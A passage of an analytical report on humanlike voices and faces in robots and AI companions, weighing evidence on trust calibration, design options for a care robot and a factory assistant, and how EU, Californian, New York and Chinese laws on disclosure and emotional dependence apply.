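Measuring *f* precisely takes many participants because an accurate machine makes few errors. Someone who gets 40 pieces of advice from a robot that is right 80% of the time hears eight wrong ones. If everyone were equally likely to follow wrong advice, a study would need about 50 people per persona for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in *f* from 0.6 to 0.5. The real number would be higher because some people are more likely to follow wrong advice than others.

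## What the evidence implies for limits on humanlike design

Designers have to give each new robot a voice and a body, and lawmakers have already begun to regulate humanlike AI, so both must act before an experiment shows whether a mismatch makes people more selective in their trust. How much the missing evidence matters depends on why they want to limit humanlike design.

Calibrated trust is one reason to limit humanlike design, and honesty, privacy and emotional dependence are separate reasons. If an experiment found that a humanlike voice changed neither *h* nor *f*, that would weaken the calibration argument for keeping such a voice out of a homework robot. It would not affect whether a companion robot should tell a widower that it missed him, because that claim is misleading however good the robot's advice is.

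### Four design rules

| Design rule | What it assumes | Whom it could harm | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistently humanlike persona, with disclosure | Users stay careful if they know they are dealing with an AI | People who confide in it, and people who miss or forget the disclosure | Users trust a poor system as readily as a good one |
| Consistently machine-like persona | Recognising a machine makes users careful | People who cannot follow a distorted voice, or who reject useful help | Users obey it because they think machines don't make mistakes |
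| Deliberate mismatch | Oddness makes users check doubtful answers | People who reject good advice they needed | Users get used to it, or distrust right and wrong answers alike |
| Cues that change with confidence | The system can tell when it is likely to be wrong | People who believe a confident wrong answer | Users misread the cues, or the system is confident about its errors |

Gong and Nass's talking-head study is the best evidence for a consistent persona, but people trusted its human version no more than its synthetic one. Disclosure seems too weak to offset the risks of a humanlike persona. In the British chatbot experiment, seeing the chatbot's instructions made people harder to persuade, but a label alone did not. A robot that first tells users it often gets history dates wrong might therefore calibrate their trust better than one that only says it is an AI. However, the experiment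 tested a warning about motives, not accuracy.

A machine-like persona never misrepresents what the system is, and it may protect privacy, since students gave the fully synthetic head much shorter answers to intimate questions. It does less to calibrate trust, because people followed the evacuation robot through the smoke even though it was plainly a machine.

Deliberately adding a mismatch as a safeguard has the weakest support. It did not change people's behaviour in the experiment led by Alimardani, and even if a mismatch lowered trust generally, that would help only where wrong advice was common or harmful enough. This counts against the safeguard, but the evidence also gives little reason to forbid a robot that has a human voice because people understand it easily and a mechanical body because it is cheap.

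Only cues that change with the system's confidence are meant to both raise *h* and lower *f*, though so far people have interpreted such cues crudely. Designers can add them to a humanlike or a machine-like persona, but the cues will not stop a lonely user from becoming dependent on either.

### A care robot for an isolated older person

Some care homes already have robots that hold conversations. Caixin Global's *China Proposes Limits on AI Companion Apps to Curb Addiction* (2025) includes a photograph of an older person chatting with Xiaoxi, a care robot run by a large AI model, at a social welfare centre in Hangzhou. A similar robot could be placed in the home of George, a hypothetical 82-year-old widower with poor hearing and few visitors. It would remind him to take his tablets, answer his questions about them and keep him company in the evenings.

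The main concern with the tablets is calibration. Ratings from people over 60 suggest that George may not mind an almost human face, so an eerie one would be a poor safeguard. He is also unlikely to find out quickly that an answer was wrong. The robot should therefore read out the doses his doctor prescribed, tell him when it is unsure and offer to phone the pharmacist. It matters more that its voice is clear than that it sounds robotic, because he could mishear a dose.

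George's attachment to the robot would remain a problem even if every answer about the tablets were right. He already knows that it is a machine. Reminding him may not weaken the bond, and Laestadius and Campos-Castillo fear that it could make someone like him lonelier. Limits on the robot's behaviour address the problem more directly. It can be friendly without claiming to love him or asking him to stay when he says goodnight, and it can suggest that he ring his daughter. The evidence of harm is too limited to justify taking the robot away, especially as George may have no other company.

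A user who develops dementia may come to believe that a person is speaking to them when the robot talks. The robot should then correct them in simple words whenever they seem confused, and carers should watch for signs that being corrected upsets the user.

George also needs privacy protection. Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, an analysis by the Chinese law firm Han Kun, that a home robot senses its surroundings continuously and that people hardly notice it collecting data. A light that shows when the microphone is on and a switch that turns it off would be more useful to George than a metallic voice, which would not indicate whether a company keeps recordings of him.

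A designer could also divide the work between two devices. A soft, animal-shaped robot like Qoobo could keep George company without seeming to know anything about medicine, while a plain dispenser with a screen managed his medication. His affection for the robot would then be less likely to make him trust the dispenser's advice.

### A robot that gives repair instructions in a factory

A trained technician might repair a packaging machine while a robot beside her tells her which valve to close and which part to remove. She is unlikely to become emotionally dependent on the robot, but she could lose a finger if an instruction is wrong. She therefore needs speech she can follow over the noise and gestures that match it. Gestures that contradicted speech led to more errors in Salem's kitchen experiment, so designing them into this robot would be reckless.

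A human voice would do little harm if it is the easiest to understand. A persona that overstates what the robot knows is more dangerous. The assistant at the pharmaceutical plant did this by speaking as if it were the machine. A plain assistant that cites the manual page for each instruction would let Maria check the instruction against its source.

A user's main problem is deciding when to check the robot's instructions. Suppose the robot gives her 200 instructions in a month and ten are wrong. If its odd voice makes her check 40 of them at random, she will catch two errors on average. If the robot instead marks 20 instructions as doubtful, and eight of those are wrong, she can catch eight errors by checking half as many instructions.

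This depends on how well the robot estimates its own accuracy. If its estimates are no better than chance, the 20 marked instructions will contain only one error on average, and Maria will catch fewer errors by checking those alone than she did with 40 random checks. For steps that could injure her, such as cutting the power, she should check the manual however confident the robot seems.

### What the law requires

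As of December 2026, the main laws focus on disclosure and emotional harm. None of the four laws in the table requires a particular voice or face.

| Law | In force since | Does it cover robots? | Disclosure | Repeated reminders | Limits on design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | 2 August 2026 | Yes, if they interact directly with people | Yes, unless it is obvious | Not in the article, but official guidance expects them in riskier settings | None on voice or face |
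| California, SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | Not by name, but its definition could include companion robots | If a reasonable person could be misled, and always to known minors | Every three hours for known minors | None on voice or face; some on harmful content |
| New York, companion law | 5 November 2025 | Not by name, but its definition could include companion robots | At the start of an interaction | Every three hours | None on voice or face; operators must have a plan for users at risk of suicide |
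| China, Interim Measures | 15 July 2026 | Not by name, but companion robots could fall within its scope | Yes | About time spent, every two hours; about AI, when users seem dependent | None on voice or face; bans inducing dependence and manipulating users |

Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design AI systems that interact with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that amendments in July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. The amendments did not change the substance of the transparency rules, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026).

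The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list calibrated trust as one purpose of the transparency rule. The systems covered include humanoid robots, robotic pets, avatars and cobots (robots that work alongside people). Industrial robots are excluded if they operate in closed settings and are not intended to interact with people.

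A robot's persona matters mainly because companies need not disclose that it is an AI if this is already obvious. The European Commission considers it more obvious when the robot has visible mechanical parts and less obvious when its voice sounds genuinely human. The exception applies only if there is almost no doubt, and companies cannot rely on it if children or other vulnerable people may use the system. If Faraday Future sold Futurist to European families, it would have to disclose that the robot is an AI, despite its mechanical head. Maria's robot might be exempt, because the Commission's guidelines accept that trained staff can know they are using an AI system at work.

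The notice has to be explicit. Tones can support it but are not enough alone, so a ring-modulated voice probably would not satisfy the rule. The system must also disclose what it is when someone asks. One prominent notice is usually enough, but the European Commission says periodic reminders will probably be needed in riskier contexts, such as those involving older people and AI companions. It also wants companies to avoid notices that people learn to ignore. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms.

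Other parts of the AI Act come closer to regulating behaviour. If George's robot read his emotions from his face or voice, whoever deployed it professionally would have to tell him so. The Act prohibits some uses of emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, so a factory robot that softened its tone when Maria sounded frustrated could be illegal.

The New York and California laws apply to systems that can sustain a humanlike relationship with a user. As enacted in 2025, neither mentions robots, but a companion robot that remembered George's earlier conversations and asked about his feelings could fit both definitions, while Maria's robot would not. California's law also excludes smart speakers that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke an emotional response. It requires operators to respond to signs of suicidal thinking, as Duan and colleagues note, but it does not regulate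 how a companion sounds.

China's Interim Measures for humanlike AI services go furthest in regulating behaviour. According to City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese law firm's translation of the full text, they cover services that imitate human personality and offer the public sustained emotional interaction. They exclude customer service, work assistants and educational tools unless these involve such interaction. A robot that only helps with homework is therefore exempt, but it may be covered if it also becomes a child's confidant.

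The Measures forbid companies to flatter users excessively, induce emotional dependence or manipulate them into unreasonable decisions. Companies may not offer minors virtual partners or relatives. When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and may not try to keep them talking, so a companion that begged George to stay could break the rules. The Measures also encourage companies to develop companionship for older people. The maximum fine is 200,000 yuan, but regulators can also order a company to stop providing the service.

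A separate Chinese draft covers "digital humans". *Digital Human Information Services Regulated* (Tang, 2026) describes these as virtual figures in non-physical environments, so the draft would apply to a talking character on a screen but not to a robot. It would require prominent labels, according to Reuters' *China proposes labelling digital humans and banning virtual intimacy for minors* (2026). The public consultation closed on 6 May 2026, and Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Administrative Measures for Digital Virtual Human Information Services* (2026) lists the responses as still being processed.

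The timed reminders in these laws suit long sessions better than long relationships. If George talks to his robot for 90 minutes every evening, he spends almost 550 hours a year with it without triggering a two-hour or three-hour reminder. He would see New York's notice at the start of a conversation, but he would learn nothing new from it. China's requirement to act on signs of dependence suits his case better, although a company may struggle to distinguish dependence from a pleasant habit.

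### Arguments over stricter limits

Some campaigners want limits on the design itself. In *Chatbots Are Not People*, a report for the US consumer group Public Citizen, Claypool (2023) argues that people can know a system is artificial and still believe there is a mind behind it. Companies profit from this because users like and trust humanlike systems more. Claypool points out that companies already spend money on making chatbots less abusive and could also spend it on making them less humanlike. The report quotes Michael Atleson, an attorney at the US Federal Trade Commission, on companies' interest in "unearned human trust".

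As evidence that people believe AI systems have minds, Claypool cites the chatbot company Replika, which received messages almost every day from users who thought their companion was sentient. This shows that some people believe it, but not how many. The British experiment gives better support for the claim that labels are insufficient, at least for political persuasion.

*人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (Guo, 2026) reports an economic argument for regulation from Chen Liang, a Chinese law dean, who expects the new rules to push companies to stop maximising immersion and user loyalty and to develop healthier interactions with clear boundaries. That may happen, but some companies responded by withdrawing features. *Are we human?* (Chen, 2026) reports that ByteDance and Alibaba moved to disable humanlike custom agents shortly before the rules took effect. Supporters of the rules may count this as a success,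 but users also lost harmless characters they enjoyed.

Critics often object that lawmakers cannot easily define what they want to limit. When China published its draft rules, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) warned that the burden on companies would depend on whether the rules covered only AI companions or virtually all chatbots. The final text excludes many ordinary tools, but Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, still criticise its definitions and its reliance on a single criterion for deciding who is vulnerable. They want regulators to consider users' mental state as well. This would protect a depressed 40-year-old whom an age-based rule would miss, but the company would have to find out about the depression, with some loss of privacy for the user.

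Limits on faces and bodies may also miss the riskiest products. Duan and colleagues argue that people can project feelings more easily onto a companion that exists only as text or a voice, because a visible machine leaves less to the imagination. They make an exception for very lifelike robots modelled on particular people. They did not test this argument with an experiment, but it is a good reason not to assume that a robot creates more dependence than an app.

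The evidence on trust calibration supports a rule against personas that claim expertise a system lacks more than it supports a general ban on human voices or faces, which it does not justify. The support for the narrower rule comes from the toy-factory study, where such claims swayed people. The rule would apply to a system that calls itself a doctor, whether its voice is metallic or human.

Honesty is enough to justify a rule against machines claiming to be human, or claiming feelings their makers cannot substantiate, without evidence about *h* and *f*. The case for protecting people from dependence requires evidence about loneliness and lost friendships, rather than about whether users can spot a wrong date. Privacy rules can protect users without restricting the persona. A provision in City-Yuwa's translation generally bars companies from training models on users' sensitive conversations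 without separate consent, which would protect what George tells his robot, whatever voice the robot uses.
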